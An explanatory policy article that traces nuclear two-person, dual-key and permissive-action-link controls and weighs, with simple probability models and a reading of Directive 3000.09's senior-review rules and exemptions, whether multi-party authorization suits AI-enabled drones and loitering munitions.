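# Dual-key and multi-party authorization for AI-enabled conventional forces

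## What do two-person and dual-key controls do, and for which weapons were they built?

Two-person and dual-key controls are rules and devices that keep anyone from using a weapon alone. The United States and its allies developed them for nuclear weapons, mostly between the late 1950s and the late 1970s. Under a *two-person rule*, two authorized people must both take part in a sensitive act, such as launching a missile, and each must be able to detect a wrong step by the other. Under *dual-key control*, two parties, often two governments or commands, must each release a weapon before anyone can use it. A *keyholder* is a person, office or machine whose approval the arrangement requires. The key may be a piece of metal or a code.

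Conventional forces have mostly done without these controls. They rely on orders, training and rules of engagement, the standing instructions on when troops may fire. But armies now field drones and missiles whose software finds the target and in some cases chooses it, which raises the question of whether some of the nuclear controls belong on conventional weapons too. The answer depends a good deal on the control, because the nuclear safeguards were added piecemeal against separate dangers. A device that keeps a thief from using a weapon, for example, may do nothing to stop a crew that misreads an order.

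### Always and never

A government wants its nuclear weapons to work whenever the proper authority orders their use, even after an attack has wrecked headquarters and radio links (*positive control*). It also wants them never to go off otherwise, whether through accident, theft or a disobedient officer (*negative control*). Peter Feaver (2017) called the tension between these goals the always/never dilemma in *Use of Nuclear Weapons Authority*, his testimony to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee.

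Feaver, a political scientist at Duke University, gave a reason for each half. If an adversary believes that a clever first strike could leave the arsenal unusable, it has a strong incentive to strike early in a crisis, so a system that fails too easily makes war more likely. A single unauthorized detonation, meanwhile, might start an escalation that nobody can stop. Measures that reduce one risk tend to increase the other. For instance, giving lower commanders launch authority in advance makes a decapitating strike less attractive but a mistaken launch more likely. Feaver thought the best balance changes with technology and with the enemy.

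Some of the "never" comes from engineering that involves no second person. American warheads carry environmental sensing devices, which block detonation unless the weapon undergoes the physical effects of its intended flight, such as spin and change in altitude, in the right sequence. A bomb dropped on a runway would not undergo them. Designers aimed for a chance below one in a billion that faulty components would cause a nuclear detonation in normal conditions, and below one in a million in an accident. A 1961 accident showed why that margin mattered. A B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and one of its bombs went through all but one of its safety steps. But sensing devices cannot detect whether a launch was authorized. A missile that a crew fires without orders still goes through its intended flight, so human controls have to prevent an unauthorized launch.

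### Two people, then two crews

The launch procedure for Minuteman, the American land-based intercontinental missile, applies the two-person rule several times. Two officers share an underground launch control center. When an order arrives, both must agree that it is valid by comparing its code with a sealed authenticator kept in a safe. The safe has two locks, and each officer can open only one. Each officer also has a launch key, and they must turn the keys at the same time, in slots too far apart for one person to reach both.

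Requiring two officers to act together stops a lone insider and gives a second person the chance to catch an honest mistake. It would not stop two officers who had agreed to act together, or one who held a gun on the other, so the crew of a second launch control center, miles away, must also send the launch command. A squadron has five centers, and any two can supply the two votes needed. This is an example of *k-of-n approval*, a rule that requires approval from any k of n keyholders.

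Having five centers when only two must vote to launch strengthens positive control but weakens negative control somewhat, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose each center has a 1 percent chance of wrongly voting to launch and, separately, a 1 percent chance of being out of action when a real order comes. With only two centers, both of them required, the probability of a wrongful launch is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. A genuine order fails about 2 percent of the time, because losing either center blocks it. If any two of five centers can launch, the chance of a wrongful launch rises to about 1 in 1,000, because any of ten pairs could wrongly vote to launch. But a genuine order fails only if at least four centers are out, which happens about once in 20 million cases. Since 1967, the Air Force has further strengthened positive control with airborne launch control, which lets a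 crew in an aircraft launch the missiles if the underground centers cannot.

The calculations assume that keyholders fail independently, and that assumption is the weak point of every such scheme. If two crews receive the same mistaken order, correctly coded, both will find it valid and turn their keys. The rule requires them to check that procedure has been followed, but nobody in the capsule is responsible for judging whether the order is wise.

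### Two governments: the Thor missiles

Dual-key control, in its strict sense, addressed a different concern. Neither Britain nor the United States wanted the other to be able to start a nuclear war from English soil by itself. Between 1959 and 1963, sixty American-built Thor missiles stood at bases in England, each with a 1.44-megaton warhead and a range of 1,500 miles. British crews operated the missiles, but the warheads belonged to the United States.

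Twigge and Scott (2000), in *The Other Other Missiles of October*, reconstructed the arrangement from archives and the memories of Royal Air Force (RAF) officers. The agreement of February 1958 made any launch "a matter for joint decision by the two governments". Orders reached the squadron through two separate channels, one from the US Strategic Air Command and one from the British Air Ministry. A British officer's key started the launch sequence and an American officer's key armed the warhead, so neither officer could launch an armed missile alone. A Time report from the period described press photographs of the American keys hanging from a major's neck and of the switch they fitted, whose two positions were marked "War" and "Peace".

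The American presence was small. In a written answer to the House of Lords, a minister said that Britain owned and manned the whole system except for the force that kept custody of the warheads (Hansard, 1983). According to the Federation of American Scientists, the American detachment also received and initiated the US release orders, ran the American communications and trained the RAF.

The keys were partly a political device. During the negotiations the British government, under attack from the Labour opposition, asked for a paragraph that "would at least appear to give the UK some physical control". The keys also replaced a slower but stronger safeguard, the original plan to store the warheads apart from the missiles. Planners calculated that the force would need 57 hours to become operational with the warheads at a central depot, 24 hours with them at the main bases, and 15 minutes with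 them already fitted. British intelligence expected no more than 24 hours' warning of a heavy Soviet attack. The warheads were fitted to the missiles in May 1960, and American custody then depended on holding one of two keys instead of guarding a store. Christian Herter, the US Secretary of State, was warned that if holding one key amounted to exclusive custody, the ally with the other key could claim exclusive custody too.

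In 1960 an RAF launch officer accidentally armed a Thor missile by leaning on the American keyway, and the manufacturer and the US Air Force set about correcting the fault in every missile. Another officer told Twigge and Scott that finding ways around the dual key was "a game we all played", apparently with constructive intent. They judge that British crews might have managed to arm the missiles without American consent, but that the reverse was almost inconceivable, because only one American took part in a launch that otherwise depended on British personnel. The British veto was therefore stronger in practice, although the two were formally equal.

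### A lock inside the weapon

A *permissive action link*, or PAL, is a coded device in a nuclear weapon that prevents arming until someone enters the right code. An inspection of NATO's forward bases around 1960 led to its development. The inspectors found allied aircraft on alert with live American nuclear weapons aboard and foreign pilots in the cockpits. At one German airfield, the only American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. When asked what he would do if the pilot suddenly decided to take off, the sentry said he would shoot the pilot, and Harold Agnew, a weapons scientist from Los Alamos, told him to shoot the bomb.

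By January 1961 Los Alamos had a written proposal for a coded switch deep inside the weapon that nobody could reach without taking the weapon apart. In June 1962 President Kennedy signed National Security Action Memorandum 160, which committed the government to fit such locks, called permissive action links (PALs), to the nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands, for both American and allied units. Turkey's Jupiter missiles did not yet have PALs during the Cuban missile crisis that autumn, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff ordered the American commander there to destroy the missiles rather than let anyone fire them without Kennedy's permission.

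The earliest locks were three-digit mechanical combinations. Later ones took four digits, which let commanders extend the two-person rule to the code itself by giving each of two people half. Electromechanical switches followed, with codes of six and then twelve digits. The more important addition was a limit on tries. A thief with a stolen weapon and a four-digit lock has only 10,000 combinations to try, and perhaps weeks to do it. If a six-digit lock disables the weapon after, say, ten wrong entries, the thief's chance of finding the code falls to one in 100,000. In the later types, tampering with the lock also disables the weapon, which then has to go back to the factory. In a 1987 study of these devices, Peter Stein and Feaver reported the prevailing belief that even a thief with the drawings and the skills of a national laboratory could not set off such a weapon without the code.

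So a PAL protects against people who have the weapon but lack permission to use it, such as terrorists, an ally's air force, or a local commander cut off in a losing battle. The locks therefore went first to weapons that such people might control. The armed services resisted them for years, then accepted them partly because locked weapons could be scattered to forward sites, where they were harder for an enemy to destroy, without loss of control. This was a rare case of a "never" device helping with "always". Installation was still slow. In 1974, when Greece and Turkey were close to war, the Secretary of Defense learned that many tactical weapons in the region had no PAL, and fitting them all took another two years. Bombers and strategic missiles received comparable controls in 1976 and 1977. The Navy resisted longest because its weapons were at sea, with no foreign custodians and little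 risk of capture, and submarines cannot count on receiving a code. Launching from a submarine instead required several keys and the participation of much of the crew, until the Navy added its own coded system.

How well a lock works depends on the habits of the people who use it. Feaver divided nuclear control into three parts, in rising order of importance: hardware, such as the PAL; software, meaning the rules for who holds the codes; and "wetware", the people. He also described a "paradox of control", in which tighter restrictions from headquarters can leave units unable to do their jobs, giving them more reason to invent work-arounds that headquarters does not know about. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, said that the unlock code at the missile silos was eight zeros for years, which would be the clearest example of such a work-around. The Air Force has denied his claim.

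### Deciding, executing, unlocking

The phrase "the nuclear button" combines three separate things: who decides on an attack, who carries it out, and what physically unlocks the weapon. In the United States, the president has "the sole authority to order the launch of nuclear weapons" (Carnegie Endowment, 2019). A crew carries out the order, and a code or switch unlocks the weapon.

When the B-1 bomber carried nuclear weapons, unlocking its bombs and authorizing their release were separate steps. On alert, the PALs in the bombs were already unlocked before takeoff, but a second coded device prevented the crew from releasing them until a separate authorization code arrived. The codes that unlock weapons are fairly widely distributed through the command system, though not to the commanders of individual weapons, so that an attack on one headquarters does not leave the arsenal useless. The military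 holds the authorization codes much more closely. The card that the president carries does not directly unlock weapons or authorize their release. It proves the president's identity to the people receiving the order. Jimmy Carter's card was reportedly once sent to the dry cleaner's in a suit, but it could not have armed a weapon.

Britain in 1962 shows how widely the three can differ. Its own bombers had no PALs. Twigge and Scott point out that this gave the head of Bomber Command, Sir Kenneth Cross, de facto control of the country's strategic nuclear weapons, together with delegated authority to attack the Soviet Union under certain conditions. Cross recalled telephoning the Air Ministry repeatedly during the Cuban crisis and getting no reply, while another senior officer at Bomber Command remembered continuous contact. Whichever memory is right, Cross was restrained by discipline and not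 by any device.

The distinction also separates two kinds of key that look identical. On the Thor, each key represented one government's decision, and the American officer was there to withhold consent if Washington had not agreed. Minuteman officers have no such decision to make. Once they have authenticated the order, their job is to carry it out, subject to the general military duty to refuse an illegal command. A proposal to put "two keys" on a drone could mean that two governments must agree to its use or that two people must act together to carry out an order.

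### When the weapon selects the target

Feaver told the senators that engineers could for decades have built a nuclear system with no human in the launch sequence, and that every generation of leaders thought the idea foolhardy. Removing the human has been easier in conventional weapons, and the Pentagon has had to define what that means. The governing text is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days and annual reviews after that, but in early December 2026 the 2023 version was still the latest public version.

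The directive defines a *semi-autonomous weapon system* as one intended to "only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Software may perform many functions, including the final homing, as long as the operator chooses the target. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Just Security, 2026) gives the example of the early Switchblade 600, a loitering munition, which is a small drone that circles until it dives on its target and explodes. A human piloted it for most of the flight and gave up control only for the final dive, when its guidance could follow the chosen target even if the radio link failed.

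An *autonomous weapon system* is one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator." The Israeli Harpy drone, in service since the early 1990s, detects enemy radars and attacks them without a human choosing which one, and Just Security says it arguably meets this definition. Ukrainian intelligence has described a more recent example, the V2U, which Russia began using in February 2025 and which can reportedly use AI to select and strike targets while radio control is jammed.

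An *operator-supervised* system is a kind of autonomous weapon, though casual usage often obscures this. It can select and engage targets without an operator's approval, but its design gives operators "the ability to intervene and terminate engagements" before the damage becomes unacceptable. A familiar example is the Phalanx gun on American warships, which in automatic mode fires at incoming missiles by itself while a sailor watches and can stop it.

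The same hardware can move between these classes. Anduril, an American arms maker, has marketed its Altius drone with an "operator on the loop", which is the supervised arrangement. But according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, the operator makes the final decision to engage or abort, so in practice the drone is semi-autonomous. Switching it to supervised operation would take a new procedure and perhaps a software setting, and the change would not be visible from the outside, whereas a PAL is a physical part of the bomb.

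### The steps of an engagement

A control could be placed at different points in an attack. For targets that appear during an operation, American doctrine divides the attack into six steps, which soldiers call the kill chain. The right-hand column below lists the functions that software may perform in a weapon that still counts as semi-autonomous under Directive 3000.09.

| Step | What happens | What software may do |
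|---|---|---|
| Find | Sensors pick up something that may be a target | Acquire possible targets and cue them to the operator |
| Fix | The force establishes what it is and exactly where | Identify it |
| Track | Sensors keep hold of it as it moves | Track it |
| Target | Commanders choose a weapon, check the law, the rules of engagement and the position of friendly troops, and approve or refuse | Put targets that the operator has already selected in order of priority |
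| Engage | The crew fires and the weapon travels to its target | Time the shot and home in |
| Assess | The force judges the damage and whether to strike again | The directive's list gives no example |

In this sequence, the nuclear controls cluster between the approval and the shot. In the five-phase Thor countdown, for example, the crew entered the targeting data in the second phase and turned the keys in the fifth. By the time anyone touched a key, the target was a fixed point on a map, and whoever consented to the launch consented to that target.

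An autonomous weapon selects its targets after activation, so a person who turns a key at launch approves a search. A semi-autonomous weapon can come close to this. Under the directive, an operator may select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but a type of tank would be too broad. In a Just Security example, a brigade sends a drone swarm against a formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. When the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The definition doesn't settle whether the swarm may now search for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the group, and the officer who approved the strike can no longer say.

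## Why can the nuclear rules not simply be copied?

Nuclear controls protect weapons that are few, almost never fired, and immensely harmful if fired wrongly. Conventional weapons differ in all three respects, as well as in the consequences of failing to fire and in how their control depends on communications.

### Five differences

The easiest difference to measure is the number of weapons. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates that the nine nuclear-armed states held about 12,187 warheads in January 2026, with 2,100 to 2,200 of them on high alert. President Zelensky says Ukraine alone makes about 10 million drones a year and is aiming for 20 million (Struck-Feshchenko, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*, 2026). At the current rate, Ukraine makes as many drones in about eleven hours as there are nuclear warheads in the world. By October 2026,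 deliveries were running at almost 3.7 times the 2025 level (Powers, *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry*, 2026). Many of these drones are simple ones that a pilot steers by camera, and they hardly need more control than an artillery shell does. But a safeguard that takes even a few minutes of trained labor per weapon becomes expensive at that scale.

Frequency of use differs even more. Nuclear weapons have been used in war twice, both times in August 1945. American and British aircraft dropped 29,199 bombs during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, according to the advocacy group Human Rights Watch. Ukraine now makes about 300 long-range drones a day and plans to reach 1,000, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine Plans to Launch 1,000 Long-Range Drones Per Day Against Russia* (2026). If an approval procedure failed once in a thousand uses, a nuclear force might never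 have a failure, but a force launching 1,000 drones a day would have about one a day. Repetition may also make keyholders less careful. A real launch order would be the first of a Minuteman officer's career, whereas a drone officer who has already approved thirty requests that day may not read the next one closely.

A wrongly fired conventional weapon usually does limited damage and is much less likely to start the kind of escalation an unauthorized nuclear detonation might. That damage can still be terrible, as when an American strike hit a girls' school in Minab, Iran, on February 28, 2026, and killed 123 children. A Pentagon investigation found that outdated intelligence and AI-assisted targeting had contributed, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

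The harm from failing to fire is harder to compare. Being unable to answer a nuclear attack would be a catastrophe, but one missile that stays in its silo matters little when hundreds of others can launch. In conventional war, the harm from a single refusal depends on the target. If an officer declines to attack a parked truck, another drone can come back in an hour, but refusing to fire at an incoming missile may leave no second chance to save a ship.

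Commanders can also overestimate how urgent a strike is. In 2003 the United States launched fifty rapidly planned air strikes against Iraqi leaders, whom it regarded as fleeting targets. A Defense Department source told Human Rights Watch that the military did not adequately estimate civilian harm for all of these strikes, because it thought it had no time. None of the fifty killed its intended target, and four that the group investigated killed 42 civilians. Refusing those four strikes would have sacrificed little, though nobody could have known that beforehand.

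Nuclear and AI-enabled conventional forces both depend on communications, but they need to send different information. A nuclear launch order can be short, because planners have already chosen the target and the two keyholders sit in the same room. Governments have also paid for backup channels, such as the airborne launch crews. A distant second keyholder for a drone may need a current picture of the target, sent over a link that the enemy is trying to jam. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that an autonomous system may act where communications are denied, and faster than a commander can intervene. A remote keyholder is therefore hardest to reach in the conditions where autonomy is most useful. Putting both keyholders at the launch site avoids this problem, but they can judge only what they know before launch.

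### What a second key buys

A simple model with hypothetical numbers illustrates the trade-off. Officers submit requests to attack. A request is valid if a fully informed commander would approve it. At a minimum, the target must be military, the expected civilian harm must not be excessive and no friendly troops can be in the way. Every other request is bad. Each keyholder approves a valid request with probability 0.9 and a bad one with probability 0.05, and the keyholders' errors are independent.

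With one key, the force misses 10 percent of valid requests and approves 5 percent of bad ones. Under a two-of-two rule, both keyholders must say yes:

- A valid request passes with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so the force misses 19 percent.
- A bad request passes with probability 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, or 0.25 percent.

Under a two-of-three rule, a request passes if all three keyholders approve or if exactly two do, which can happen in three ways:

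- A valid request passes with probability 0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.729 + 0.243 = 0.972, so the force misses 2.8 percent.
- A bad request passes with probability 0.05³ + 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 = 0.000125 + 0.007125 = 0.00725, or 0.725 percent.

The last two columns show what happens to 1,000 requests if 900 are valid and 100 are bad.

| Rule | Valid requests missed | Bad requests approved | Missed attacks per 1,000 requests | Wrong uses per 1,000 requests |
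|---|---|---|---|---|
| One key | 10% | 5% | 90 | 5 |
| Two-of-two | 19% | 0.25% | 171 | 0.25 |
| Two-of-three | 2.8% | 0.725% | 25.2 | 0.725 |

Moving from one key to two-of-two makes the force miss 81 more valid attacks (171 − 90) and prevents 4.75 wrong ones (5 − 0.25). The second key is therefore worth having only if a wrong attack does more than about 17 times (81 / 4.75) as much harm as a missed valid one, where harm includes whatever the government cares about, such as lives, ground or the goodwill of allies.

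Two-of-three authorization produces fewer wrong uses and fewer missed valid attacks than a single key, so the only argument against it is that it requires two more keyholders and their time. For every 1,000 requests, two-of-two prevents another 0.475 wrong uses compared with two-of-three but misses about 146 more valid attacks. Two-of-two is therefore better only if a wrong use is more than about 307 times as harmful as a missed valid attack. A government might well believe this of a nuclear weapon, but it would be strange to believe it of a drone aimed at a truck.

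Economists have applied the same arithmetic to investment projects. *Human fallibility and economic organization* (1985) covers the simplest case, in which requiring two approvals squares both the probability of accepting a good project and the probability of accepting a bad one. In *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, Sah and Stiglitz (1988) analyzed committees in which k of n members must approve, and found that the best k rises as bad projects become more common or more costly. It also rises as the committee grows, but by less than the number of new members, so a force that adds keyholders should not usually require all of them to agree. Their model assumes that everyone shares the same goal and differs only in judgment, so it covers honest mistakes but not a disloyal launch officer or an ally with its own interests.

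### When keyholders make the same mistake

Like the Minuteman example, these figures assume independent errors. If the other keyholders always give the same answer as the first, two-of-two and two-of-three both approve 5 percent of bad requests, the same as a single key, and the extra keyholders only add delay. If the second keyholder copies the first half the time and judges independently the other half, two-of-two approves about 2.6 percent of bad requests, about ten times the rate for fully independent keyholders.

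An extra key can do more harm than good when keyholders rely on the same faulty data, because they may approve the same bad requests but hesitate over different valid ones. In the model, a force with such keyholders would approve 5 percent of bad requests and miss 19 percent of valid ones.

AI-assisted targeting makes shared errors more likely, because several people may rely on one system's output. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, warn that people over-rely on automated systems even when other information contradicts them. A second person may not do much to prevent this. In cockpit simulations, students working in pairs followed an automated aid's false instructions about as often as students working alone, although their instruments showed that the aid was wrong.

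*When Intelligence Fails* (Orenstein, 2026) analyzes the Minab strike as an intelligence failure. A second officer who consulted the same outdated information would probably have approved it too. A second key is much more useful if its holder has separate evidence, such as data from a different sensor or a photograph taken that morning. Even separate evidence can be wrong. In 2003 American forces tracked Iraqi leaders through satellite phones whose reported positions were accurate only to within 100 meters. Before one strike on Saddam Hussein in Baghdad, a human source reportedly confirmed the phone data, but the source was wrong.

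### Matching the keys to the order

If the case for a second key depends on how much harm a wrong use would do, the number of keys should increase with the harm that one order can do. *Meaningful human command* (2023) cites a forecast of a task force in which hundreds of people deploy several thousand robotic systems, some of them in swarms. In such a force, one approval might release a hundred weapons, so it may merit more keys than the launch of a single missile.

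A swarm also achieves more when the order is right. If a wrong order and a missed order both do a hundred times as much harm, the ratio between them stays the same, and so does the break-even of 17. The argument for more keys therefore needs a basis other than the swarm's scale.

Part of the burden of multi-party authorization is the time keyholders spend checking orders. Checking one order for a hundred drones need not take a hundred times as long as checking an order for one, so the time per drone can fall. Sah and Stiglitz found that a committee should be larger when each member costs less. A two-of-three rule that would be too burdensome for every small drone might be practical for a swarm.

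The stronger reason is that a single order concentrates the risk. Suppose one keyholder approves a hundred drones separately, with independent errors. In the model, one request in 200 ends in a wrong use (0.1 × 0.05), so there are on average 0.5 wrong launches per hundred drones, and the chance that all hundred go wrong is practically zero. If the keyholder approves all hundred in one order, the average is the same, but there is a 1-in-200 chance that the whole swarm attacks wrongly. A two-of-two rule cuts that chance to 1 in 4,000. A government that fears one massacre more than the same number of deaths spread over a year has good reason to accept the drawbacks of a two-of-two rule.

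The United States has already tied approval to expected harm by raising the rank of the approver. In 2003, Secretary of Defense Donald Rumsfeld reportedly had to authorize any target with an estimate of more than thirty civilian casualties. Central Command, the headquarters running the war, also identified about two dozen especially risky targets that went to President Bush for approval. Such a threshold depends on accurate estimates, because if a rushed estimate is too low, the request never reaches the higher-ranking approver. Governments can also change the threshold. The Trump administration lowered the authorization level for lethal force and in 2025 ended a program to reduce civilian harm, as Allam reported in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (2026).

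A threshold for swarms would have to depend on the area and duration of the search as well as the number of drones, because fifty drones allowed to search a town for an hour could do more harm than fifty missiles aimed at surveyed bunkers. It would also have to cover total launches over some period. Otherwise a commander in a hurry could stay under it by splitting one order for a hundred drones into ten orders for ten.

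### The probabilities are unknown

An officer could fairly object that nobody in a war knows these probabilities. Sah and Stiglitz assume that the share of good projects and their payoffs are known, but wartime records are much poorer. A senior Central Command official told Human Rights Watch that the process for assessing strikes afterward was "broken" because it could not keep up with the fighting. In July 2026, more than four months after the Minab strike, members of Congress were still demanding the Pentagon's findings, as Stewart and Ali reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (2026).

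Even a complete record of approvals may reveal little. In 2003 commanders proposed more than fifty strikes above Rumsfeld's threshold, and he approved every one. His staff may have already removed the bad requests, or his approval may have been a formality. The enemy can also change the numbers, for instance by planting decoys.

The break-even rises from about 17 to about 188 if only one request in a hundred is bad, and falls to about 1.9 if half are bad. It is too sensitive to such changes for any staff to use the model to calculate the correct number of keys for a real operation.

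But some of its conclusions don't depend on the numbers. As long as keyholders are fallible and independent, a mandatory second key blocks some bad requests and some valid ones. It becomes more worthwhile as bad requests become more common or more harmful, so other things being equal, an army that expects decoys should want more checking than one attacking surveyed bunkers.

A force can also test the independence assumption in peacetime. Exercise controllers could mix bad requests with valid ones and count how often both keyholders approve a bad one. With the model's error rates, independent keyholders would both approve about one bad request in 400. If they both approve one in 20, the second key adds no protection. A few hundred trials would be enough to distinguish the two rates.

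## What does senior review under Directive 3000.09 require, and what escapes it?

The United States already has a form of multi-party authorization for autonomous weapons, but the approval happens in the Pentagon, often years before anyone fires one. Under Directive 3000.09, three senior officials must approve certain autonomous weapons before formal development begins, and three must approve them again before troops can use them in operations. This *senior review* applies to a type of weapon, so the officials who approve a new drone have no part in deciding when a unit launches one or what it targets.

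### Three officials, twice

The Department of Defense directive requires three officials to approve a weapon subject to senior review before formal development: the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-ranking officer in the armed forces. A second approval is required before fielding, with the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment replacing the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. At either stage, any one of the three can block the weapon.

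In a major program, formal development begins at "Milestone B", when the Pentagon commits to engineering a product. Smaller programs reach that stage after a preliminary design review. Laboratories can therefore build and test early prototypes without the three officials' approval. Fielding means making a weapon available for operational use, however it was bought, so a service that sends a few experimental drones to a war zone for use in combat is fielding them.

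The officials must verify the following points at each stage.

| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design lets commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | Equipment, doctrine and training have demonstrably allowed them to do so, within the law of war and the rules of engagement |
| Limits on an engagement | The weapon finishes within the time, area and other limits its users intend; otherwise it stops or gets further input from an operator | No separate check |
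| Risk to non-targets | The design and the plan for using it take account of this risk | No separate check |
| Failure and tampering | The design reduces the chance and the consequences of failure | The safeguards are in place, and someone is monitoring for changes that could cause failures |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests, including against enemy countermeasures | Tests have assessed performance, and shown that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly to correct bad behavior |
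| Operators | Covered under human judgment | Training is adequate, and operators can understand the controls, see the weapon's status, and switch functions on and off |
| AI principles | Plans exist for meeting the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI | Deployment and use will meet them |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |

These three keys are more like those on the Thor missiles than those on Minuteman, because one approver answers for policy, one for technology or purchasing, and one for military need. One may object for reasons the others would never consider. But their evidence is less separate than their interests, because a single working group supports all three, with members from the under secretaries' offices, the Joint Staff, the lawyers, the testers and the Pentagon's AI office. If the tests missed a flaw, all three approvers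 will probably miss it too.

The directive sets no numerical threshold for any of the checks. It calls for "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as expected. It defines minimizing failure as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and adds that this does not mean eliminating all risk by never attacking. This is the same always/never dilemma, and the directive leaves reviewers to decide the balance.

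To be 95 percent sure that a drone attacks the wrong thing on fewer than one flight in 1,000, officials would need about 3,000 independent, realistic test flights without a single wrong attack. If the true rate were exactly one in 1,000, the probability of *n* flights in a row without a wrong attack would be 0.999ⁿ, which falls to 5 percent at about 3,000 flights. Even then, the result would hold only for the terrain, targets and enemy tricks that the tests included.

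A flaw that the officials miss in review is also present in every copy of the weapon, whereas an officer's bad decision to launch affects one mission. If the officials approve a drone whose true error rate is one in 500 and the services launch 10,000 of them, the services should expect about 20 wrong attacks.

### One munition and four questions

The directive includes a flow chart for deciding whether a weapon needs senior review. Imagine that the Army proposes a loitering munition that flies to a box five kilometers on a side and searches it for up to 40 minutes. Its software can recognize armored vehicles, and it dives on the first one it finds. The operator chooses the box but not the vehicle. A yes to any of four questions would spare it the review:

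1. *Does an earlier approval cover it, or is it meant to be used only as a semi-autonomous weapon?* The munition is new and its software selects the target, so the answer is no. Adding a second mode in which the operator picks the vehicle would not change that, because weapons with both modes need review.
2. *Is it an operator-supervised system that defends an installation or platform with people aboard against sudden or massed attacks?* No, because it goes looking for enemy vehicles.
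3. *Is it an operator-supervised system that defends remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles or vessels?* No, for the same reason.
4. *Does it apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment?* No, because it carries explosives.

The munition therefore goes to the three officials. If they approve, the Army can develop it but has to come back with test results before fielding it.

An approved weapon needs a new senior review, at both stages, if changes to its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures are substantial enough to put it outside the original approval. A small software fix would not require one. But suppose the approval covers attacks on armored vehicles in open country, and a year later the Army wants to use the munition against supply trucks in towns. That would probably require a new review, because both the targets and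 the operating environment would change.

Many updates would fall in between. If the enemy starts draping its tanks in netting, engineers may retrain the recognition software within days, and the fielding review requires them to have shown that they can reprogram it quickly. But the retrained model might count as a substantial change to the algorithm, which would send the munition back through two rounds of approval. The directive has no test for "substantially", such as a maximum change in error rates, so a program office could submit every update out of caution or none to save time.

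The service that wants the weapon first judges whether it needs senior review. The working group will advise on that question, but only when a service or agency asks. Pentagon purchasing rules are supposed to make a program document any claim to an exemption before development and again before fielding. That leaves a record for an auditor but doesn't require anyone outside the program to agree with the claim.

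### The four exemptions

Each way out of the flow chart, apart from an earlier approval, corresponds to an exempt class:

- Semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to work autonomously.
- Operator-supervised weapons that select and engage materiel, meaning military equipment, in local defense against sudden or massed attacks. They may defend installations with personnel or platforms with people aboard.
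- Operator-supervised weapons that select and engage materiel to defend deployed drones and other uncrewed vehicles or vessels.
- Autonomous weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to materiel, such as some kinds of jamming.

An exemption removes only the senior review. The weapon still needs testing, a legal review and approval through the ordinary purchasing system.

The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons is the widest, and its boundary is imprecise. The directive counts some "fire and forget" missiles as semi-autonomous even though they lock onto a target after launch. The crew must use tactics and procedures that make it likely that the seeker, when it switches on, will find only the targets an operator selected. A missile that flies for 30 seconds toward a column of tanks that an operator has just seen fits this description, but the imagined munition does not, even though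 it might carry the same seeker. It is unclear whether that munition would qualify if it searched for three minutes, in a box 500 meters across, around a column that a scout had reported, because the directive sets no search time or area at which a semi-autonomous weapon becomes autonomous.

A change of settings can also take a weapon outside its exemption from senior review. The directive orders combatant commanders not to use or modify an exempt weapon in a way that falls outside its exemption without the senior approvals, but it does not require a lock to enforce this rule.

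Speed is a poor reason to exempt defensive systems from senior review. A crew may have only seconds to stop an incoming missile, too little time for three officials to approve each shot, but the review takes place before the weapon reaches the crew. Experience is a better reason, since navies have operated automatic guns like the Phalanx for decades, and their usual targets are missiles with nobody inside. But the exemption is not limited to such targets. An aircraft counts as materiel even with a pilot aboard, and the exemption covers weapons like the Patriot air-defense system, which shot down friendly aircraft in 2003.

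The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles is even broader in one respect, because it does not require the attack to be sudden or massed, or the defense to be local. A government that would accept the loss of a cheap drone boat has less reason to let a machine fire quickly to defend it than to defend a ship with 300 sailors aboard, yet the directive exempts the defensive weapons for both from senior review.

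Some systems fall outside the directive, including mines, cyber tools, unguided munitions and autonomous systems that are not weapons. The exclusion of non-weapons matters most for AI, because software that recommends targets to a headquarters is not ordinarily a weapon system. The missile that attacks the target may be semi-autonomous or guided by hand, so AI can influence the choice of target without any step requiring senior review. The investigation of the Minab school strike found AI-assisted targeting partly to blame, and a review limited to autonomous weapons offers little protection against such an error.

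### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive does not define its central phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment", though its glossary defines "failure", "fielding" and "operating state". It also does not require a *human in the loop*, meaning a person who approves each attack before it happens. An autonomous weapon can by definition attack without such a person, and the senior review exists so that officials can approve such weapons.

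The word "appropriate" is deliberately vague. In 2018 the US government told a United Nations meeting in Geneva that the term was flexible because the right level of human judgment differs between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. In its view, people could exercise that judgment by deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, without having to control it manually.

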